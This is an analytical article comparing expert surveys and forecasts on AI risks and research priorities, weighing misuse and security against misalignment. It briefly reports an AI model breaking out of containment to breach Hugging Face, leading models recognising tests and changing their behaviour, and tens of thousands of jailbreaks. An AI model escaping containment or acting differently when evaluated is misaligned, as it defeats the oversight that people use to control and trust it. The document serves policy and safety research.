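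Average severity is also a crude measure of danger. The team calculated it by averaging the level numbers, weighted by the points each level received. Suppose one expert gives the five levels 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points. Her average is 3.5. A colleague who gives them 0, 10, 30, 60 and 0 points also averages 3.5, though she sees a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe and he sees none. If each level is valued at its smallest loss, her expected loss is about $20 billion and his is about $60 million. On the scale, the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" is one point, the same as the step from "negligible" to "minor", although the first may involve billions of dollars and the second only thousands.

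The chance of catastrophe is therefore the more useful column for readers who care mainly about the worst outcomes. It separates the five risks more clearly, with false information well below the top two.

### Misuse, insecure systems and misaligned AI side by side

Unusually, the study puts AI security and alignment on the same scale, but its categories need explaining. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is misuse, because it requires a person to use AI as a weapon. Fraud and deliberate disinformation are also misuse, but the study puts them in two separate categories. "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" combines system security with adversarial robustness. It covers flaws in AI systems, software tools and hardware that let attackers gain access, steal data or manipulate a model into unsafe behaviour. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is misalignment.

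"Lack of capability or robustness" refers to systems that perform unreliably when conditions change, such as a medical program that fails on patients unlike those in its training data. It requires no attacker, so it differs from adversarial robustness despite the similar name.

The remaining category, "dangerous capabilities", topped the list and overlaps with the others. It refers to AI that is good at deception, persuasion, hacking, weapons design or copying itself. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues explain that these abilities can cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. They accept that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs both in this category and in the one for weapons and cyberattacks. Because the category covers both misuse and misalignment, its top ranking doesn't show whether the experts ranked security above alignment.

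The comparison then looks like this, with figures rounded where Saeri and colleagues round them:

| Category | Meaning in AI security terms | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations | Among top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% (first) |
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% (joint fourth) |
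| AI pursuing its own goals | Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Below the top five |
| AI security vulnerabilities | System security and adversarial robustness | Over 5% | 5 to 10% | Below the top five |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Reliability without an attacker | Over 5% | 5 to 10% | Below the top five |

Misuse scores higher than misalignment in every column, by about four points under business as usual and three with mitigations. But only 84 and 125 experts rated the two risks, and the interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, so a gap of four points is too small to rely on. Misalignment missed the top five for average severity, but its raters gave it a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is higher than the figure for false information and about the same as that for competitive dynamics, both of which made the list.

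Attacks on AI systems themselves are harder to rank. With mitigations, the panel gave them a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, so they could be almost level with misalignment, at 9 per cent, or several points below it. They rank below weapons and cyberattacks, which stayed at 12 per cent. Security vulnerabilities were also outside the top five for severity.

System security probably ranks low largely because the list separates causes from consequences. If a spy steals a model's weights and a terrorist uses the copy to design a pathogen, the deaths fit best under weapons and cyberattacks. An expert asked how much harm will "occur from" security vulnerabilities may not count those deaths, even though the theft made them possible. Saeri and colleagues treat good system security mainly as a remedy, and they name protecting weights as a measure that could reduce many risks at once.

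The panel also thought that insecure systems threaten some victims much more than others. It rated companies that supply data and computing power as barely vulnerable to most AI risks, but security vulnerabilities were one of four exceptions. Banks and insurers also got high vulnerability ratings for this risk. A security flaw in a model that a bank uses can be very costly for the bank without causing a global catastrophe, and such losses count for little on a scale designed to identify catastrophes.

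The study splits loss of control across several categories. Axios reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This cyberattack would fit the study's definition of "weapons and cyberattacks" only if a person had used the model to carry it out. Otherwise, it would belong under dangerous capabilities or misalignment. The experts gave their last answers eight months before the breach, so their ratings don't reflect it.

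Some experts already saw the risk categories overlapping. In the summary of comments on misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 leading models could complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks alone, which would make sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure possible. Another thought that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from human values built into the model. These two disagreed about whether misalignment is possible at all, and averaging their answers doesn't resolve that. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about subjects such as cybercrime, where estimates can draw on past cases.

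The last column of the table comes from a separate question. Every panel member saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralization (23.5 per cent) and deliberate disinformation and surveillance (22.1 per cent). Loss of a shared sense of reality tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6 per cent. If everyone had used all three choices and spread them evenly, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks got about twice that, though nearly three-quarters of the panel did not choose them.

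This question avoids one weakness of the ratings, because the same people compared all the risks. Misuse also came first here, which makes its lead in the ratings a little more believable. But concern and severity don't always match. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks stand out more to people who work in other fields, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

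### How much the panel expects precautions to help

Experts rated all 24 risks as less severe in the scenario with pragmatic mitigations. Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misalignment.

The chance of a catastrophe from misuse (weapons and cyberattacks) fell by 43 per cent, and the chance of one from misalignment fell by about 47 per cent. These figures do not support the view that alignment is hopeless or that security is the easier problem.

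Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for the large reductions at the top of the list: experts may find those risks easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a high number may have more room to fall. The study doesn't show which is right. The researchers also didn't ask how well particular measures would work or what they would cost, so the study is a poor guide to where to spend money, which other surveys cover directly.

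The written comments are more pessimistic than the averages. On misalignment, several experts doubted that current measures are adequate, and one complained that "we have no unified theory" of how goals emerge in AI systems. On misuse, a panel member expected cyberattacks by states and others to be "a permanent fixture". Another argued that dangerous capabilities emerge as models grow, so these capabilities are hard to predict or control even with precautions.

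Experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent, even with mitigations, for five risks: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm (12 per cent); inequality and unemployment (11 per cent); and power centralization (11 per cent). The result for environmental harm is a reason for caution about the rest. It rates the power use and materials of data centres as about as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI-assisted weapons, and it comes from at most 34 people, all of whom claimed expertise in that subject. Specialists may know their own risk best, but they may also have specialised in it because it alarms them.

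### Can all these probabilities be right together?

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the 18 were independent, like separate throws of dice, the chance of getting through the five years without any of them would be at most 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, or 15 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 85 per cent or more:

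1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

If the higher published figures replace the 10 per cent where they are available, and the remaining six risks count at 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 94 per cent, or around 81 per cent with mitigations. Few people who study AI risk would accept an 85 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 as a fair summary of their views.

At the other extreme, the risks might depend on one another completely, so that any smaller risk leads to a catastrophe only when the largest one does. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 21.5 per cent, the same as for the largest risk alone. The 24 ratings are therefore compatible with a chance anywhere from about one in five to near certainty.

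Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the risks up, because they didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. The warning is reasonable, since one powerful model could help hackers, propagandists and weapon makers alike. The categories also overlap, so a single engineered pandemic could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics and governance failures, also on the list, do harm largely by making other risks worse. Even with considerable overlap, the total could still be very high. For example, if the 18 risks amounted to five unrelated dangers with a 15 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 56 per cent.

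The overlap also makes the highest estimates look inconsistent. Dangerous capabilities are supposed to include harm through both misuse and misalignment. If weapons and cyberattacks have a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, misalignment has a 17 per cent chance, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 34 per cent. The panel gave dangerous capabilities 21.5 per cent. The figures can be reconciled, since some weapons need no unusual AI capabilities and the two dangers may well arrive together. But it is just as likely that three groups of experts answered different questions without considering how their answers should fit together.

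Averaging may also make the panel look more pessimistic than most of its members were. If eight of ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other two put it at 85 per cent, the average is 21 per cent, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that members disagreed most sharply about how many points to put on "catastrophic", and a few high answers there would have this effect.

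The coherence check makes the individual figures hard to take literally, but it doesn't prove that the panel contradicted itself. No single set of experts rated everything, so no one had to believe in an 85 per cent chance of catastrophe. The figures are more useful for comparing risks than for predicting how often catastrophes will happen.

Saeri and colleagues partly agree. They describe the figures as a summary of expert beliefs, not tested frequencies, and note that small changes to the scale could push a risk above or below 10 per cent. They add that specialists in a subject often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. To support the figures, they cite forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that agree with the panel's "within an order of magnitude", which allows a tenfold difference, such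 as that between 2 and 20 per cent.

They nevertheless argue that many risk frameworks in other fields would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. The argument doesn't depend on exact figures, since even a tenth of that risk would be alarming if the catastrophe meant a million deaths. It is much weaker if the experts were mostly thinking of accumulated financial losses.

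### What forecasters expected six months later

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys about the future of AI. In the ninth survey, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered questions about deadly catastrophes, smaller disasters, cybercrime, the decline of democracy and government limits on AI releases. Many questions came with two scenarios for 2030, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

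In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the question closest to the Delphi study was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Superforecasters are reputed to worry less than specialists about disasters, but here they were slightly more worried. The two groups usually disagree about disasters much more extreme than one with 50 deaths.

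If such an event happens at all, experts and superforecasters both put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four and by 2035 at one in two. Multiplying the one in four by each group's overall probability of the event gives a chance of roughly 16 per cent by 2031 for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

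The Delphi panel gave a single risk, weapons and cyberattacks, a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Such a catastrophe should be much rarer than the event LEAP asked about, because it excludes accidents and its death threshold is a million rather than 50, although the financial threshold is the same. Part of the difference between the estimates may be that LEAP asked about one event, whereas the Delphi panel could add up five years of losses and also count a collapse of democracy or privacy. The Delphi panel may also have been more pessimistic. Either way, LEAP's results do not support the view that experts in general see a one in five chance of AI killing a million people by 2030.

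Its question about truly enormous disasters points the same way. LEAP asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert answered:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so these figures can be far below the Delphi panel's without contradicting them. Saeri and colleagues cite older tournaments in which forecasters, using a threshold of 800 million deaths, gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. The institute says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a very small base.

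Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow very large before governments stepped in. Some expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings that lead to protective rules. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

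LEAP is less useful for choosing between security and alignment, because its two questions about disasters combine deliberate and unintended harm. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon and a power grid failure caused by faulty AI software would both count. In their written reasons, the forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and transport accidents and deliberate weaponization by people were named noticeably less often.

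Forecasters thought a fatal AI error in a water or power system at least as likely to cause a major disaster as most kinds of attack. Such an error is a failure of reliability rather than misuse or, in most cases, misalignment, and reliability did not make the Delphi panel's top five. The studies' different thresholds may explain much of this difference, since a software error can plausibly kill 50 people, but killing a million would take something much larger. Cyberattacks are prominent in both studies, which suggests that experts take them seriously as a cause of both moderate and extreme harm, although "cyberattacks" in LEAP could include attacks that an AI agent starts without orders.

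Only the question about cybercrime deals purely with deliberate harm. LEAP asked how much money victims will report losing to the FBI, the American federal police. In 2025 they reported nearly $21 billion, about twice the $10.3 billion of 2022. The median expert forecast was:

| AI progress up to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

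The experts saw a one in four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if AI progressed rapidly. Those who expected high losses argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, who have to protect old computer systems and people who are easy to fool.

The median expert expects reported losses from cybercrime to grow by about 14 per cent a year up to 2031 if AI progress is slow and 22 per cent if it is rapid. Both rates are below the roughly 27 per cent a year recorded between 2022 and 2025, even though the rapid scenario assumes that machines can outdo the best human workers. The experts may have assumed that defenders will also use AI, or they may have been reluctant to extend a steep curve. The $24 billion gap between the two scenarios in 2031 is a better estimate of what they think rapid AI progress would add than either forecast alone.

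Whether cybercrime losses pass the Delphi panel's $100 billion threshold for a "catastrophe" depends heavily on how an expert counts them. If losses reported to the FBI followed a straight line between the forecasts for slow progress, they would total about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. An expert who added up the five years and attributed 60 per cent of the losses to AI would find that cybercrime in one country had passed the threshold. For an expert who counted only a single attack, that attack would have to cost almost five times as much as all the cybercrime Americans reported in 2025.

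Most of the money would go to fraudsters. Many forecasters expected deception to drive the increase, through faked voices and videos, automated selection of victims and personalized messages. The Delphi study put fraud in its own category, separate from cyberattacks, and it ranked in neither the top five for severity nor the top five concerns. Experts seem to regard fraud as a large and nearly certain harm that is unlikely to become a catastrophe.

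## Which safety and security research experts would fund first

Between December 2024 and March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 experts which research would do most to prevent an AI disaster. The Delphi panel and the forecasters judged how likely such disasters are, but were not asked this question. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) found that the IAPS experts would first fund ways to detect dangerous abilities in AI models and to monitor AI agents. They considered protecting model weights about as important, but were less sure that $10 million would achieve much there.

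The team divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas in 20 categories and left out policy work. It invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers it had picked as examples of work in each area, and about one in ten took part. Of the 43 who described themselves, roughly half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government.

The survey has had three names. Respondents answered it as a survey of AI "assurance and reliability", and O'Brien and colleagues published it as one of "reliability and security". ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lists a version titled *Expert Survey* with "safety and security" in its subtitle. The areas and scores are the same, so the last title doesn't mean respondents had to choose between safety and security.

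### Importance times tractability

Respondents chose the categories they knew about and then judged two statements on each area within them.

The statement on importance was that "resolving the core challenges" of the area and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage, a much lower threshold than the Delphi panel's, which was a million deaths or $100 billion. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million in extra funding for the area over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements".

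"Strongly disagree" counted as 1 and "strongly agree" as 5. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get what they call the area's promise, which can be at most 25:

promise = average importance × average tractability

Access control means letting only a few authorised people and programs reach a model's weights, for example by requiring several people to approve a request. Four experts gave it an average of 4.75 for importance, so three must have strongly agreed with the statement and the fourth agreed. Only two areas scored higher on importance, and one tied with it for third place. Its average for tractability, however, was 2.75, and only four areas scored lower. Multiplying the two averages (4.75 × 2.75) gives 13.06, which ranks access control 44th among the 76 areas that had enough ratings to score.

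Multiplying the scores for importance and tractability favours areas that do fairly well on both. Defences against poisoned training data scored 3.75 on each, for a product of 14.06. Access control's two scores also add up to 7.5, but they are less even, so their product is lower and access control ranks eight places below. O'Brien and colleagues wanted this effect because they think an area should be strong on both counts to deserve priority.

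The product of the importance and tractability ratings can't be read as an estimate of how much harm $10 million would prevent. The importance rating measures how sure an expert is that solving an area would make a significant difference, not how large that difference would be, so two areas could both get a 5 even if solving one would save ten times as many lives. Experts also rate importance assuming that someone will put the solutions into practice, but rate tractability only on progress. The product also leaves out how much others already spend, which Gekker and colleagues include in their cost-effectiveness score.

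### Tests and monitoring lead the list

The six areas with the highest products were:

| Place | Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
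| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |

Tests for weapons knowledge and hacking ability mainly address misuse, while tests for scheming, and for models that deliberately do badly to hide what they can do, are more about alignment. Research on both kinds of danger ranks near the top when it is about detecting them. O'Brien and colleagues count nine of the top 15 areas as evaluation, detection or monitoring. Theories of why neural networks learn so well ranked at the bottom.

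In comments explaining their choices, respondents said evaluation offered many chances for measurable progress. Several wanted to borrow methods from experimental psychology, such as checks that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Five said the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent. O'Brien and colleagues add that a company may have an incentive to satisfy regulators by understating what its model can do, so it may invest too little in finding hidden abilities.

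Some comments were critical. One respondent worried that research on emerging abilities would also help developers build more capable models, which could cancel out the gain in safety. Others pointed out that software for monitoring agents has much in common with surveillance, and wanted funders to keep it out of direct government control.

The survey's wording probably favored tests as well. A new test is the kind of "measurable" advance that a small team can finish in two years. A way of making models safe may take much longer, and it is harder to show that it has worked. A test prevents deaths only if someone sees the result and then delays or changes the model, and the importance statement assumes that this happens.

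Testing may also have become harder since the survey closed in March 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a conference of more than 100 scientists, officials and company staff, reports that some leading models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour. Apollo Research saw so much of this in one version of Anthropic's Claude that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Work on better tests is therefore more important, but an expert who rated its tractability 4 or 5 in early 2025 might rate it lower today.

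### Security and alignment compared

These ten areas show how the two fields came out further down the list:

| Field | Area | What it involves | Importance | Tractability | Product | Place of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Multi-agent security | Protecting groups of interacting AI agents from attack, including by one another | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 8th |
| Security | Confidential computing | Running a model in a sealed part of the hardware that outsiders can't read | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23rd |
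| Security | Weight security | Encrypting the weights and guarding the keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31st |
| Security | Access control | Limiting who and what can reach the weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44th |
| Security | Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection | Spotting and blocking inputs that trick a model | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51st |
| Security | Robustness to perturbations | Withstanding small, carefully chosen changes to the input | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65th |
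| Alignment | Model organisms of misalignment | Studying simplified models that show how alignment fails | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.70 | 22nd |
| Alignment | Debate | Having AI models argue while a person judges | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32nd |
| Alignment | Eliciting latent knowledge | Getting at what a model knows but doesn't report | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39th |
| Alignment | Iterated amplification | Using weaker AI systems, step by step, to train stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 | 47th |

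Neither field is clearly ahead. Model organisms and confidential computing have almost the same product of importance and tractability, as do debate and weight security. Two of the survey's categories cover the security of models and the hardware they run on, with 13 scored areas between them, and two cover alignment techniques and training methods, with 12. The security areas average 4.0 for importance and 3.3 for tractability, and the alignment areas average 3.6 and 3.4. The products average 13.1 for security and 12.2 for alignment. That difference is small on a scale that goes up to 25, and different people rated the two groups. These four categories leave out the tests at the top of the list, some of which are about alignment.

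The differences within AI security are larger. Experts rated the three system security areas in the table at least 4.5 for importance, but the two adversarial robustness areas only 3.75 and 3.25. Four of these areas had only four raters each. On importance alone, access control would rank joint 3rd, weight security joint 11th, jailbreak defences joint 46th and robustness to perturbations 61st.

O'Brien and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that a company can notice and block a jailbreak but can't take back stolen weights. Respondents had to consider harms that kill over 100 people or cost over $10 billion, and a theft may have seemed more likely than a jailbreak to lead to one.

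Experience may also have made experts pessimistic about robustness. Researchers have worked on perturbations for more than a decade, and attackers still succeed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. A funder could take that number as a sign that the problem is urgent or that another $10 million won't solve it. The survey captures these judgements in two separate ratings, but they can't be distinguished once the ratings are multiplied together.

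Multi-agent security ranked highest of the ten because it scored well on both measures. Every area in its category came in the top 30, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts increasingly worry about what happens when many AI agents interact. But the seven people who rated these areas had chosen the category themselves, so their high ratings may not reflect how worried other experts are.

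### What a larger budget could change

O'Brien and colleagues list access control among the areas that are critical but too large for $10 million and two years, along with supply chain integrity (checking that nobody has tampered with the hardware or software a model depends on), weight security and confidential computing. Such work combines hardware, software and machine learning, and they think it needs large programmes lasting several years. They suggest that governments pay for these, since few others can. IAPS's *Expert Survey* web page recommends tests of dangerous capabilities and better oversight and monitoring to funders with less than $10 million and two years to spend.

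Changing the budget in the question could change the order a great deal. Suppose the survey had offered $200 million over five years, and that experts had then given each of these four areas a 4 for tractability while every other score stayed the same. The last column shows their places if the budget were so large that all 76 areas became equally tractable, which leaves only importance to separate them:

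| Area | Place at $10 million | Place if its tractability were 4 | Place by importance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 44th | 6th | Joint 3rd |
| Supply chain integrity | 41st | Joint 9th | Joint 7th |
| Weight security | 31st | Joint 13th | Joint 11th |
| Confidential computing | 23rd | Joint 9th | Joint 7th |

The exercise favors security, because a larger budget would also help other areas. But tests for dangerous abilities have less room to rise, since they already score about 4.25 out of 5 for tractability. Even if they agreed on the facts, a government with hundreds of millions to spend could reasonably put access control near the top, and a small foundation could reasonably choose not to fund it.

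Nobody asked the respondents what a larger budget would achieve, though, and a low tractability score can have other causes. Researchers may not know how to solve the problem, in which case more money would mostly fund more failed attempts. This seems more likely for eliciting latent knowledge, which scored the same 3.25 as weight security, than for encryption or access rules, which engineers in other industries have used for decades.

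The main obstacle may also be adoption rather than research. The companies own the models and the data centres, so an outside team can design an excellent system for protecting weights and have no way to make anyone install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev) makes a similar point about safety in general, arguing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If that also holds for access control, a law or a condition in a government contract might do more than any research grant.

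Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a separate ranking by security specialists, lends some support to O'Brien and colleagues' reading. It also describes many of the most important tasks as among the hardest to carry out and more than any one organisation can do alone.

### How far to trust the order

The 53 respondents gave 546 assessments, or about five per area. Of the 76 areas with a score, 62 had between three and nine ratings for each statement, so one person can change an area's rank considerably. If one of the four experts who rated access control had scored its tractability two points higher, its average tractability would have risen to 3.25 and the product to 15.44, and it would have ranked 26th instead of 44th.

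O'Brien and colleagues dropped the other 29 areas because two people or fewer had rated them on one of the statements. These included every area of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, so those subjects are unranked, not low-ranked. Tests for whether AI can do AI research are also unranked, although leading researchers interviewed a few months later called the automation of their own work one of the most severe risks.

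Another concern is that respondents were rating their own fields, as in the Delphi study. An expert in weight security has a professional interest in saying weight security matters and deserves funding. Because the answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for such a bias. The possible bias makes it less impressive that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements, since most researchers presumably think something in their own field is worth doing.

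Still, many experts gave low ratings to subjects close to their own. Ten people rated reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one AI system supplies the judgements used to train another. They gave it 3.1 for importance and 2.8 for tractability, and it ranked 69th. The three who rated research on how training algorithms find good solutions gave it only 2.0 for importance. These scores would be hard to explain if everyone had simply promoted their own subject.

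Averages can also hide deep disagreement. Data-centre security came 34th, and its seven raters gave it an average of 4.14 for importance. O'Brien and colleagues also published the variance, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Only two sets of answers fit both the average and the variance, and neither includes a neutral answer. Either five people strongly agreed that data-centre security is important and two disagreed, or four strongly agreed, two agreed and one strongly disagreed.

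Data-centre security had the third-highest disagreement when the team combined the variance for importance and tractability. Three other areas of hardware security were also in the top ten for disagreement: tamper-proofing, monitoring built into hardware, and chips that compute on encrypted data. The experts agreed most about finding hidden abilities, multi-agent security and validating methods for looking inside models. A funder who picks hardware security takes a bigger gamble on which experts are right, though it may be worth it if the majority on data-centre security is correct.

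For these reasons, O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. The broad preference for tests and monitoring is fairly solid because it is based on many areas and some of the largest groups of raters, but the difference between 31st and 32nd place is meaningless.

### The Singapore Consensus: priorities without a ranking

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists priorities that experts agreed on, but does not rank them. A committee of eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, compiled a draft from earlier research agendas. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss it, and the organisers published the final version after several rounds of comments.

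It sorts technical research into three groups: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The contributors call for research on almost everything O'Brien and colleagues asked about, including tests for dangerous abilities, robustness to jailbreaks, and ways to make AI do what people intend. They mention model theft when discussing outside audits, because an auditor needs deep access to a model and a thief could exploit that access. They assign no scores and do not rank the groups.

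A process like this tends to produce long lists. Mentioning both debate and encryption can satisfy the participants who care about each, whereas a ranking would have to place one below the other. The agreement is still valuable because the contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and several government institutes. A government can cite the list as evidence that a subject is worth studying, but can't use it to choose between two good proposals.

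The contributors suggest one criterion that the IAPS survey lacks. They single out "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rival companies or countries can share without giving up much of an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aircraft safety. Their first example is agreed limits on risk. Tests for dangerous abilities only partly qualify, because a company may want to warn its rivals that a new kind of model can help criminals, but the methods for bringing out a model's most dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

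The conference met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition is more selective. It still has no scores, but the contributors name three priorities as critical because of what happened over the previous year. The first is preventing and withstanding misuse, especially in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. The second is the safety of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The third is testing and controlling AI that resists oversight. The first two concern misuse mainly or in large part, and the third concerns alignment and loss of control. The contributors also devote a separate section to society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because incidents had kept growing despite prevention efforts.

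The new edition differs from the IAPS ranking on one subject. Its contributors want methods that remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, or keep it out of the training data, so that users can't easily put it back. The closest areas in the IAPS survey are limits on a model's ability to do harmful tasks (ranked 62nd) and targeted changes to a model's behaviour, including making it forget things (67th).

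The difference may come from the passage of time. In 2026, the contributors estimated that open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its training to refuse harmful requests, so keeping harmful knowledge out of the model is one of the few safeguards left. But five people or fewer rated each of the two areas for IAPS, and they disagreed strongly about the first, so the low rankings may also be due to who happened to answer.

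### What laboratories should do: a survey from 2023

The IAPS team modelled its survey partly on one that the Centre for the Governance of AI ran in spring 2023, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Experts rated how far they agreed that companies trying to build AGI should follow each of 50 practices. Of the 92 people invited, 51 answered, a far higher rate than IAPS achieved. About half worked for such companies, and most of the rest worked at universities, think tanks or other non-profits.

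Answers ran from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". These are the places of the main security practices, with two others for comparison:

| Practice | Average | Place of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | 2nd |
| Using the best available safety and alignment techniques | 1.7 | 7th |
| Having a plan for security incidents | 1.7 | 8th |
| Protecting against espionage | 1.6 | 15th |
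| Sharing information about threats with other companies | 1.5 | 20th |
| Following information security standards | 1.5 | 21st |
| Requiring two people for critical decisions | 1.4 | 23rd |
| Building up to military-grade security | 1.4 | 25th |
| Tracking all copies of the weights | 1.3 | 35th |

Tests for dangerous capabilities already ranked near the top, which O'Brien and colleagues see as support for their own result. Alignment techniques came just ahead of the highest-ranked security practice, but their averages round to the same number.

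The differences in support are smaller than the ranking suggests. On average, respondents supported all 50 practices, with an overall mean score of 1.39. Alignment techniques and military-grade security are 18 places apart, but their scores differ by only about 0.3 on a scale with a four-point range. Schuett and colleagues suspect that vague wording made agreement easy. An expert could support "adequate measures" against espionage without saying what they were or how much they should cost.

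Most respondents in 2023 thought companies should have military-grade security, which meant defences that grew with a company's models until they matched or exceeded those of an intelligence agency. These answers aren't enough to decide what to fund, mainly because respondents didn't have to take the money for this security from anything else.

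## How security specialists order the work within AI security

In a study that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, security specialists rated AI security projects for RAND and Irregular. They gave the highest importance score to a US policy for deterring foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI. An online collection of trustworthy guidance on AI security scored highest on the study's measure of cost-effectiveness. The experts in the research-funding survey judged both alignment and security work, but these specialists compared security projects only with one another, so their ranking can't show whether security should come before alignment.

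### From 68 projects to 18 priorities

The researchers invited 30 senior people to preliminary interviews, and five accepted: an American official, a British official, one person from industry and two from the non-profit sector. The interviews helped the researchers draw up a list of 60 possible projects. The researchers then held a workshop for 14 specialists: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The specialists added their own ideas, and the researchers removed duplicates, which left 68 projects. Each participant rated these from 1 to 5 for importance before discussing the reasons in a small group.

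Seven other experts rated how much effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for groups already working on each project. They counted only work aimed specifically at that project and large enough to make substantial progress, which excluded student projects and hackathon demonstrations.

Auditing was the only project in the top ten on both measures, so the two lists together contained 19 projects. Gekker and colleagues merged three information-sharing projects into one and added the project ranked eleventh for cost-effectiveness, which gave them 18 priority areas.

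### How a few top marks decide the order

Before averaging the importance ratings, the team converted them into points:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

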